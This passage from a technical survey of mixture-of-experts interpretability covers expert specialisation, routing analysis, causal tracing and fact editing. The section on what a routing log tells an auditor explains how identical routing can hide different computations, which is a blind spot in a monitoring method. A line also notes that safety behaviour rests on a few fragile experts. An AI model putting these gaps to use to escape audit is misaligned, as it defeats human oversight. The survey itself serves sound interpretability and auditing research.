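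A decisive test would compare models that differ only in design. Researchers would train an MoE model and two dense models, one matching its active parameters and the other its total parameters, on the same text in the same order, and repeat this from several random starts. To make the search for readable neurons comparable, they could divide the dense layers into groups of the same size and number as the experts, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues did in *MoEfication*, and give each group the same number of test tokens. They would choose the best neurons on one set of text and score them on another, then record everything else that activates those neurons in ordinary text. Varying the number of active experts while keeping the total fixed would separate the effect of sparser routing from that of a larger search.

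Adding an MoE model with a frozen random router would help show where the expert neurons' readability advantage comes from. If its neurons were as readable as those of the ordinary MoE model, the advantage would come from dividing the layer into blocks. If they were no more readable than dense neurons, the advantage would come from what the router learns.

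## Observation of released models: what experts specialise in

Anyone who runs an open-weight MoE model can record which experts its router picks for each token. Researchers have done this for years and still disagree about what the experts specialise in. Some find that the choice of expert depends on the topic, such as law or biology. Others find that it depends on words and grammar, or that the same few experts dominate regardless of topic.

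### Topics or words

In reports from before 2025, what experts specialised in varied by model. According to *RouterInterp*, Mixtral's developers found that experts showed little preference for particular sources of text, such as scientific papers or code, and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. OpenMoE's developers found that experts specialised in particular tokens regardless of context, while DeepSeek-V3's report showed that text from different domains was routed to clearly different experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that OpenMoE's result came from too little training.

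Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, measured topic preference as the share of a domain's tokens that reach a given expert:

$$\text{domain specialisation}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, and $N_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those tokens routed to expert $E_i$. OLMoE routes each token to 8 of the 64 experts in each layer, so even routing would send 12.5% of tokens to each expert. One expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers. On general web pages, the experts' shares were much closer to even.

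By the same measure, every Mixtral expert stayed close to the 25% of tokens that even routing would give it, on every kind of text. The two models therefore do differ, and the disagreement isn't only about method. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one dense layer and stayed similar. Load balancing over small batches is another possible cause.

An expert with a high score for a domain may still process mostly other text. If arXiv makes up 2% of all text, it accounts for at most 16% of the text that an evenly loaded expert processes.

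For each word, Muennighoff and colleagues also measured the share of occurrences for which a given expert was the router's first choice. In one middle layer, one expert received most occurrences of "Iraq", "Lebanon" and "Egypt", and another received most occurrences of "daughter", "father" and "husband". A third specialised in terms such as "GHz" and "sq", which are common in scientific papers and probably in code too. That may be why papers and code often use the same experts in this layer, so an apparent preference for a topic can come from its vocabulary. These examples come from the words with the highest shares for each expert, and some of those words may have occurred only ten times in the sample.

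In later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the token it had just read. Routing also settled early. After 1% of training, about 60% of expert choices matched those of the finished model, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

Topic preferences are also weak in at least one newer model, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde) repeated Mixtral's test on this model, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. It divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. A few experts strongly preferred code or arXiv, but most ratios were close to 1. On this scale, OLMoE's arXiv expert would score about 8 if its overall load were even.

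### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts, which they call the standing committee, dominates in every domain. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, into nine domains and averaged the routing weight that each expert received in each domain. They then took the experts that ranked among the top $k$ in at least eight of the nine domains and kept those that no other candidate beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank.

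The table covers three layers of each model.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 3 to 4 | 61% to 71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 3 to 5 | 51% to 67% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2 to 3 | 30% to 44% |

The committee receives most of the weight in two of the models and less than half in OLMoE. Committees appear even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which already has two shared experts to handle what all text has in common. Across the three models, the average overlap between two domains' top experts was about 0.87, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. In OLMoE, two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts.

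Wang, Xu and colleagues report a Gini index of 0.90 for OLMoE's routing weights, averaged over domains. The index would be 0.875 if eight of the 64 experts shared all the weight equally, so nearly all the weight went to about eight experts. That can't be true of OLMoE's text in general, because its load on web pages is fairly even.

Much of the committee's dominance may come from the format of the test. Unless they specified otherwise, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same way, for example with "Answer:", whether the subject is law or chemistry. They also cite supplementary evidence from web text, where endings vary more.

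*MoEXViz* (2026), an interactive viewer that traces routing back to single tokens, gives a very different picture of OLMoE. Six of the eight most-used experts in OLMoE's last layer differed between biomedical and legal prompts. Two random sets of eight would differ in seven on average. The comparison used only five prompts per domain.

In a case study, words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated committee members, while the experts activated by technical terms varied. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax and that other experts supply specialised knowledge. The evidence is better for syntax than for reasoning, since an expert can process a word like "Suppose" at the start of a question without doing any reasoning.

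They built committees only for domains whose routing they could tell apart from the rest. Routing can therefore differ between domains even when the leading experts are the same. The committee also depends on how many experts the model may use. When they ran OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained.

Wang, Xu and colleagues highlight three layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite where removing the committee from just one layer cut the model's correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. The researchers did not systematically compare this with removing other, equally busy experts, so the drop may show only that a layer works badly without the experts that carry most of its routing weight.

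### Similar vectors, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute specialisation to the router's simplicity. The router multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ with one row per expert, which gives the experts' scores $Ph$. Tokens with nearly the same vector must therefore get nearly the same scores.

To make this precise, they use the fact that token vectors vary mostly along a few directions. Let $\Pi_r$ be the projection that keeps only the $r$ main directions. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$,

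$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j\rVert \le \lVert P\,\Pi_r\rVert\,\lVert \Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\rVert + \lVert P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. It is at most the router's greatest sensitivity to the main directions times the distance between the tokens along those directions, plus a remainder that is small if the main directions capture most of the variation.

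Suppose the sensitivity is 2, the tokens are 0.1 apart and the remainder is negligible. Their scores are then at most 0.2 apart, so the gap between any two experts' scores changes by at most 0.28 from one token to the other. If the lowest-scoring chosen expert scores more than 0.28 above the highest-scoring rejected one on the first token, both tokens get the same experts.

The bound guarantees similar scores for tokens with similar vectors, but tokens with very different vectors can also get similar scores, as happened in the five models that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested. Their results support their abstract's claim that similar vectors are sufficient for similar expert use, but not its claim that they are necessary.

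This account is consistent with both of the older answers. In early layers, a token's vector depends mostly on the token itself, so its routing does too. In later layers, the vector contains more context. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming one, gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts for both in its first layer, but fewer of the same ones in later layers. Whole passages with less similar vectors also tended to use less similar sets of experts. Vectors were less similar between web pages and mathematical texts than between passages from the same collection.

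So experts can appear to specialise by topic without the router representing topics separately. To explain why two passages share experts, a researcher has to explain why the model represents them similarly. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding those representations, which remains an open problem in dense models too.

They also show how load balancing affects what the router responds to. Suppose each token's vector is $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi_i$ is individual. They prove, for a simplified balancing loss and small scores, that a router close to the minimum satisfies

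$$P\mu \approx c\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $c$ is a constant. The common part then adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it doesn't affect which experts win.

This may explain why balancing over small batches suppresses specialisation. In a batch that is all code, whatever distinguishes code from other text belongs to the common part, and the balancing loss trains the router to ignore it. If the next batch is all French, the common part includes whatever distinguishes French. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick did not train models to test this explanation.

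In gpt-oss-20b, which was reportedly trained with a balancing loss, the token vectors became more alike with depth, but the router's scores did not after layer 11. The router had learned to suppress the direction those vectors shared. Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without that loss, showed no such suppression. However, its developers also used a different optimiser, and its token vectors did not become more alike with depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

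### Authors, answers and depth

The geometric account predicts broad trends, but Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing is often counterintuitive at a finer level. They ran 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 questions from a student mathematics contest through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of expert use, then compared these sets.

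The sets of experts used overlapped by about 60%, both for solutions to the same question by different authors and for solutions to different questions by the same author. For two sets of equal size, this means that they share three quarters of their experts. Two solutions to the same question by the same author overlapped far more. A text's author therefore affected routing about as much as the problem it solved. All of these texts are contest mathematics, so routing could still differ more between subjects such as mathematics and law.

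Routing on a prompt also poorly predicts routing on the answer. Ling-mini, another MoE model, was tested on pairs of requests, such as one for a plain explanation of a concept and one for a mathematical explanation of the same concept. Expert use was nearly identical while the model processed the two prompts. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts did not predict which.

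The most extreme case was in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, which used almost the same experts when processing prompts as different as a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen based on their use on one handwritten paragraph. This raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but it raised the loss on generated text substantially, so the removed experts mattered for generated text.

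They suspect that the final layers are preparing the first few tokens of the reply, which are nearly the same for every prompt because gpt-oss-20b begins its reasoning in a fixed format. Removing the special formatting around the prompt reduced the effect, and a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't write out its reasoning showed no comparable effect.

### Unrelated topics in one expert

Text contains far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert has to cover several. These could all belong to one field, as anatomy, diseases and surgery belong to medicine, or they could be unrelated, like anatomy, tax law and football. Lasy and colleagues argue that they are unrelated and call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with features that share neurons.

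They give two theoretical reasons. One is that features that rarely occur together interfere less with each other, so an expert can combine anatomy and electronics with less error than anatomy and disease.

The other reason is load balancing. Balancing over small batches pushes the router to spread every subject across all the experts, so each expert handles some medicine and some of everything else. This argument applies only to models balanced that way. Qwen3, which balances over the global batch, would be a good test of it, but Lasy and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE instead.

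To find out what drives the router, they applied SAEs to the residual stream. For each expert, they defined a routing margin $m_i$, which is the expert's score minus the score it must beat to be chosen. The contribution of feature $f$ is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^{\top}\, \nabla_x m_i$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's strength, $d_f$ is its direction and $\nabla_x m_i$ is how the margin changes with the stream. Suppose a feature has strength 3 and each unit raises the margin by 0.5. It contributes 1.5, so if the expert was ahead by 1.0, removing the feature would probably cause the router to drop it.

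SAE features predicted routing well. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers using them had an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the same number of raw residual-stream values and 0.30 for the token alone. Token identity was more informative in OLMoE, where the token alone scored 0.56, compared with 0.74 for SAE features and 0.67 for raw values. Raw values did better than SAE features in one of the five gpt-oss layers tested, the one where the SAE reconstructed the residual stream worst.

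Lasy and colleagues then took the 20 most important features for each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject should have all its features in one cluster. If the features fell into 50 equally likely clusters at random, they would occupy $50 \times (1 - 0.98^{20})$, or about 16.6, clusters on average. In the deepest layer tested in each model, an expert's features occupied an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

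The experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features, but far from specialising in one narrow subject. The comparison with a single cluster is strict, because a broad field such as medicine could span several of the 50 clusters. But clusters usually differ in size, which would bring the chance figure below 16.6 and closer to the measured values.

Lasy and colleagues picked an expert at random from gpt-oss-20b and found that it responds to a mixture of things: words for injuries such as "bruised", punctuation in code and legal citations, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

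RouterInterp turns 45 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features per expert into a written description. A second language model then uses the description to judge whether the router would select the expert on new text. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a list of the expert's most frequent tokens. On OLMoE it was 0.60, compared with 0.34. Not all of this gain comes from the SAE, because descriptions of the gpt-oss experts that a language model wrote from ordinary passages, without SAE features, scored 0.42.

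The descriptions are still approximate. With one of the SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, their precision was 0.47, so more than half of the predicted selections were wrong. Adding features improved the scores but made the descriptions longer.

These mixed roles need not contradict the narrow-task labels of Herbst and colleagues. Those labels describe an expert's strongest outputs, while RouterInterp is meant to account for all the tokens the router sends to that expert.

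Herbst and colleagues found that the words OLMoE's experts promote become much more distinctive in late layers. This fits the finding that routing in those layers follows the next token more than the current one. Lasy and colleagues suggest that tokens that look unrelated may share an expert because they need the same operation, but they leave this to future work.

### Paths across layers

An expert with many roles may become easier to interpret when combined with the experts before and after it. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, study the sequence of experts that a token visits. They first split its vector at each layer into two perpendicular parts:

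$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad P h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The router's scores depend only on the visible part of the vector, while the chosen experts process both parts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vector has 2,048 dimensions and the router matrix has 128 rows, so the visible part has at most 128 dimensions.

Across six models, the visible part predicted the top-scoring expert in its own layer about 99% of the time, as it should by construction, but the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's expert 65% to 75% of the time. Each router therefore uses different information from the one before, so two tokens that share an expert in one layer may go to different experts in the next.

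Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. "Overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning shared one path through these experts, while "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat shared another. The team also followed 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the paths differed visibly depending on whether the colon came before a variable's type in Python, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also reports paths for punctuation, names and verbs of speech, including in a model with ordinary routing.

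Paths are bound to be more specific than single experts. Nine layers of 32 experts each give about 35 trillion possible paths, and 10 million tokens can take only a tiny fraction of them. An auditor would have far more paths than experts to label, and many paths might never appear in the labelling sample.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the visible part accounts for the paths' meaning by clustering tokens using each part separately and then the whole vector. At least 95% of the clusters were interpretable in all three cases. Ten tokens from a visible-part cluster included 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind part, where most clusters repeated a single token. This suggests that routing captures something more general than word identity. However, the visible part also has far fewer dimensions, and they report no comparison with a random part of the same size.

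### What a routing log tells an auditor

A routing log lists the experts that ran on each token. It is easy to produce, requires no added network, and can help flag unusual text. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 web passages, the routers assigned a lower probability to the top-ranked expert on average. They did not measure how often this signal would raise false alarms on ordinary text. A harmful request in fluent English might not produce the signal.

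The log has to cover the model's answer as well as the prompt, since prompts with nearly the same routing can lead to answers with very different routing. A complete log is also sensitive. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research in which routing patterns leaked information about users' queries.

A model can produce a familiar routing pattern while computing something unfamiliar. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router's input can change along at least 1,920 of its 2,048 dimensions without affecting that layer's choice of experts, although the experts process those dimensions. The change might alter routing in a later layer, but it may not. Two inputs, such as one about a bruise and one about a resistor, can use the same expert for different purposes and produce identical entries in the routing log.

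Frequent use of an expert also doesn't establish that a behaviour depends on it. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes domain experts, which the router prefers on one kind of text, from driver experts, which change the model's performance on that text when perturbed. Researchers can identify only the domain experts from routing logs.

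## Causal tests: can a behaviour be traced to particular experts?

An expert may run on every medical question and still be unnecessary because other experts contribute much the same thing. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) looks for the opposite case, experts that are needed for a correct answer even though the router gives them low scores.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics that developers use to choose which experts to delete: how often an expert runs, its average routing weight when it does, and the size and variability of its output. They used five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each of 200 tokens, they compared the increase in loss from removing the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic with the increase from removing the one that ranked lowest. Removing the highest-ranked expert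 was not reliably worse for any statistic in any layer, though with 200 tokens the test could miss small effects. An expert's routing weight on the token being tested predicted its importance only in OLMoE's last layer. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) also found that router weights and token counts did not track the harm from removing experts in Qwen1.5-MoE.

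One reason is redundancy. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in one OLMoE layer, for one token at a time. In the five early and middle layers they tested, this raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, or about 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, or 54% in perplexity. Where removing seven experts has so little effect, any rule for choosing a single expert to remove will look safe.

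### Three ways to remove an expert

"Removing an expert" can mean different things. Take the earlier example of a layer with expert scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, whose output was $0.73\,E_1 + 0.27\,E_2$. Removing the first expert can give three different results:

| What happens to the rest of the layer | New output |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | $0.27\,E_2$ |
| The remaining expert takes over the lost weight | $E_2$ |
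| The router picks a substitute and rescales the weights | $0.71\,E_2 + 0.29\,E_3$ |

When Engmann and colleagues remove an expert, they leave the rest of the layer unchanged, which isolates what the expert was adding. But the layer's output may then be unusually small, which could cause some of the damage. *Awakening Dormant Experts* redistributes the removed expert's weight among the remaining experts. A third method allows another expert to take the removed one's place. This tests whether the model can work without the expert, so an expert with a good substitute will appear unimportant. With all three methods, later routers receive a changed input and may select different experts, which can hide the effect or add to it.

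Some experts also affect almost all of a model's behaviour. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces extreme values in the residual stream of Qwen3-30B-A3B to three experts, one in each of three early layers. If removing one of these experts made the model get a capital city wrong, that would not show that the expert had anything to do with capitals. An ablation therefore needs a comparison with other experts or other behaviours.

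### Restoring one expert

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) damaged a factual prompt and tested which expert could repair it. One prompt was "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the right answer and "Milan" as a wrong one. They measured the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one.

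They first ran the prompt normally and saved the outputs of the MoE layers. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, "Virginia State Route 33", which lowered the margin. In this corrupted run, they replaced one MoE layer's output at the last token with the saved one and measured the recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \text{margin}_{\text{patched}} - \text{margin}_{\text{noised}}$$

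After trying every MoE layer on 128 facts, they chose layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested it on 128 new facts.

To restore a single expert $e$, they took its weighted contribution $c_e$ in each run and added the difference to the corrupted layer's output:

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noised})$$

An expert that did not run contributes zero. Lu and colleagues kept the layer's routing unchanged, with no substitutes or rescaling. They considered only experts that ran on at least half of the first 128 facts, so that one or two lucky cases could not decide the result. From these they picked expert 69, which had the highest average recovery.

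| What they restored in the corrupted run | Average recovery on the new facts |
| --- | --- |
| All of layer 44 | 0.90 |
| Expert 69 | 0.46 |
| Another expert that ran in the same layer | 0.06 |
| Expert 69, with its contribution taken from a different fact | −0.03 |

Expert 69 therefore accounts for 51.4% of the layer's average recovery. It also did better than the active expert with the most similar routing weight, even after Lu and colleagues scaled both contributions to the same size. Expert 69 still ranked first when they split the facts differently or left out whole types of fact while choosing the expert.

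The noise lowered the margin by about 5.7 on average. Restoring layer 44 recovered about 16% of that loss, and restoring expert 69 recovered about 8%. Restoring the expert raised the right answer's probability in 67% of cases but never made that answer the model's first choice.

Expert 69 isn't specific to one fact either. It ran on 116 of the 128 new prompts; if the load were spread evenly, it would have run on about 8. It helped most with places, such as where someone worked, and hardly at all with genres, although each type had only a few test cases. Its contribution depends on the fact, since its contribution from a different fact didn't help, but deleting the expert would probably affect many facts.

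In Mixtral, the same procedure selected layer 19 and its expert 6. The layer's recovery was 0.46 and the expert's was 0.10, less than that of the other active expert. Restoring both active experts did better than restoring random pairs, but this is an easy test because a random pair often includes experts that were active in neither run and so contribute nothing. The pair also did better than the average of other pairs drawn only from experts active in at least one of the two runs. But Mixtral uses two experts per token, so tracing a fact to the pair is hardly more precise than tracing it to the layer.

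Lu and colleagues suggest that having many small experts may make facts easier to locate, but they warn against attributing the difference between the two models' results to expert size and number. The models also differ in tokenizer, training data and optimisation, and the researchers had to use a different set of facts for each.

### Removing the experts behind one fact

Models often know a fact in some languages but not in others. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used this inconsistency to find experts without adding noise. They asked GLM-4.5-Air, an MoE model with 106 billion parameters, the same question in 12 to 42 languages and compared its routing for correct and incorrect answers.

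For each answer, they averaged every expert's routing weight over all tokens and subtracted the expert's usual weight in that language. They excluded the first and last layers, where routing depends heavily on language, and about 5% of experts that had high weights on many questions. They kept experts whose weights were significantly higher for correct answers, with medians that differed by at least 0.01. This left an average of 20 of the model's 5,760 routed experts per question, and at most 25.

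Then they made the router pass over these experts and pick substitutes, and asked the question again in every language.

| Experts removed | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those chosen for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those chosen for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The chosen experts clearly matter for their own question, but the controls are less strict than they look. The method selects experts with high weights on the question, while experts chosen at random or for another question may hardly run on it, so removing them changes little. A stricter control would remove experts that ran just as much on the question but had no link to correct answers.

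About half of the correct answers survived the removal of experts, and GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that the model has other routes to the same fact. As evidence, they note that removing experts also corrected 3.9% of wrong answers, more than they would expect from repeating the questions. The method worked less well on facts that the model knew in more than 80% of the languages, and it can't be applied to facts the model knows in every language, so these well-known facts may be the hardest to locate.

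Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier blocked the experts containing the most important neurons for a type of fact (*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*). They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Blocking ten experts in Qwen1.5-MoE lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.40 for capital cities, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 for countries' languages. One expert was among the top five for capitals, languages and birthplaces. In OLMoE, the score for capitals fell from 1.0 to 0.76, a 24% drop that the abstract gives as 76%. The main results include no comparison with blocking ten other experts.

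### Driver experts

*What Gets Activated* identifies driver experts by changing an expert's routing score slightly and measuring how far the model's predictions move:

$$CE(e_i) = D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_i)$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution over next tokens, $Q_i$ is the distribution after the change, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much they differ. The paper calls this a proxy, not a complete measure of causation. An expert that already carries a lot of weight tends to score highly whatever it does. In all three models tested, the influence of driver experts peaked in the middle layers.

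The study then scaled the routing scores of driver experts and domain experts up or down, typically by about a fifth. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics.

| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts raised | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts raised | Driver experts lowered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral | 80.1% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6% | 86.8% | 81.3% | 86.8% | 75.8% |
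| Qwen1.5-MoE | 81.2% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 75.0% |

Lowering the driver experts did more harm, so the experts the router prefers for mathematics are not necessarily the ones that matter most for it. On MMLU, however, lowering the domain experts did more harm in two of the three models. The figures for raising the two groups are identical to four digits in every model, even though lowering them had different effects. The identical figures may be a reporting error. The results also include no comparison with other, equally busy experts.

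Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether running particular experts is enough to produce a behaviour. As Qwen3-30B-A3B continued neutral English prompts, they forced it to use the experts to which it most often routes Chinese religious words. English religious words became about seven times as likely as with random experts, but their probability stayed below 1% and the text hardly changed. The experts for money had a similar effect, while those for six other topics, including medicine and food, had no reliable effect. Using the experts for "nature" made nature words less likely and religious words more likely.

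Format was easier to control. Forcing the model to process a colon in Python code with the experts it normally uses for clock times raised the share of digits in its output from 9% to 79%. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that a small change in routing is enough because one digit makes the next more likely. In a brief test, Bandarkar and colleagues promoted the experts they had found for a fact, but this did not help the model answer correctly. They suspect that those experts need information from earlier layers that is missing when the model gets the question wrong.

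Some studies find that safety-related behaviour depends heavily on a small share of experts, which makes it easier to find but also more fragile.

### Causal tracing in dense models

Lu and colleagues adapted their method from work on dense models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) added noise to the subjects of 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in GPT-J, another dense model.

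This kind of tracing is coarse. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. It uses five by default and shows an example with ten. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is less than 1% of a single MoE layer, so restoring one expert is far more precise. But dense models can also be studied at a finer scale than whole layers, as with the 28 neurons behind addition in Llama 3.1 8B.

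Lu and colleagues also restored experts only at the last token of the prompt. In the dense GPT models, feed-forward layers mattered most at the end of the subject's name, so the test may have missed the experts that retrieve information about the subject.

Dense models also differ in how they recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that the earliest attention layers in Qwen-based models contribute more to factual recall than the feed-forward layers do. If the same is true of Qwen's MoE models, part of factual recall happens outside the experts.

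Tracing can also locate what fine-tuning changed. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small dense model, on three question-answering tasks, which made the reference answers more likely. Asiaee then copied activations from the tuned model into the original, choosing from 384 attention heads and 24 whole feed-forward layers. Copying five of these 408 components recovered 93% of the gain in likelihood on MMLU and all of it on biomedical questions, but only 34% on school mathematics.

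The high figures are weak evidence about knowledge. On MMLU, 89% of the gain came from predicting that the text should end after the answer, and the tuned model's accuracy was no better than chance. A change in answer format can therefore be concentrated in a few layers of a dense model. The mathematics task, which has longer worked answers, needed more layers.

### The same facts in both designs

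Lu and colleagues had no dense baseline, and Li, Wang and colleagues compared MoE and dense models only layer by layer. The closest comparison is in *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested OLMoE and the dense OLMo-7B on the same 906 items, such as capital cities and the opposites of adjectives. The researchers scored each neuron and attention head by how much its output raised the right answer's probability, then masked the highest-scoring ones. The table shows how much this reduced the share of prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions.

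| Masked components | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Ten most important attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

They conclude that the MoE model spreads its knowledge over more components than the dense model does. If so, facts would be easier to locate in the dense model, which is the opposite of what advocates of experts hope.

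The neuron comparison is uneven, however. One percent of OLMo's neurons is about 3,500, and all of them run on every token. One percent of OLMoE's is about 10,500, but if they are spread evenly over the experts, only about 1,300 run on a given token. The 96% drop could also mean that masking broke the dense model in general, and the study reports no test on other text. The models also differ in depth, active parameters and training data, and OLMoE was trained on twice as many tokens.

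The result for attention heads is harder to dismiss, because every head runs on every token in both models. Masking ten heads harmed OLMoE less than OLMo, even though ten is a larger share of OLMoE's 256 heads than of OLMo's 1,024. But the attention layers in an MoE model have no experts, and the study never masked a whole expert. Its results therefore don't show whether an expert is a better unit for locating facts than an equally large group of neurons in a dense model.

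## Editing and unlearning experiments

Editing changes a model's weights permanently, whereas ablation and patching change the model only for a single run. Most editing experiments target facts, because it is easy to check whether a model's answer has changed.

### Changing a fact in a dense model

The standard methods treat a feed-forward layer's output matrix $W$ as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations on a token, and the value is the vector $Wk$ that the layer adds to the residual stream. One request in CounterFact, a common test set, is to make a model output Google as the owner of Bing Videos, which belongs to Microsoft.

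*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced an editing method called ROME. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes it, ROME takes the activations at the last token of the subject, here "Bing Videos", as the key. It uses gradient descent to find a value that would make the model answer "Google", then adds a matrix $\Delta$ to the weight matrix $W$ so that the key produces this value.

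ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT, which handles about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME insists on the exact new value, while MEMIT settles for the closest fit. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, write the closest-fit problem as

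$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of the facts to change, $V_1$ their new values, and $K_0$ a sample of keys whose values should stay the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^{\top}\left(K_1K_1^{\top} + K_0K_0^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

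Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the key is (0.6, 0.8) for Bing Videos and (1, 0) for OneDrive, another Microsoft product. The edit has to change the output for Bing Videos by a vector $r$. The smallest update that does this is $r$ times the row (0.6, 0.8), but it also changes the output for OneDrive by $0.6r$. Using $r$ times (0, 1.25) instead makes the full change for Bing Videos without changing the output for OneDrive, but the update is 25% larger. The more similar the two keys are, the larger the update must be to keep the output for OneDrive fixed.

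Edits of this kind are narrow. ROME needs one edit for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and another for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also found that damage accumulates, with other facts changing more and more over a long series of single MEMIT edits to GPT-J. An auditor may be able to detect a ROME edit, because *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the simple form of $\Delta$ can reveal the edited layer.

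### The best place to edit

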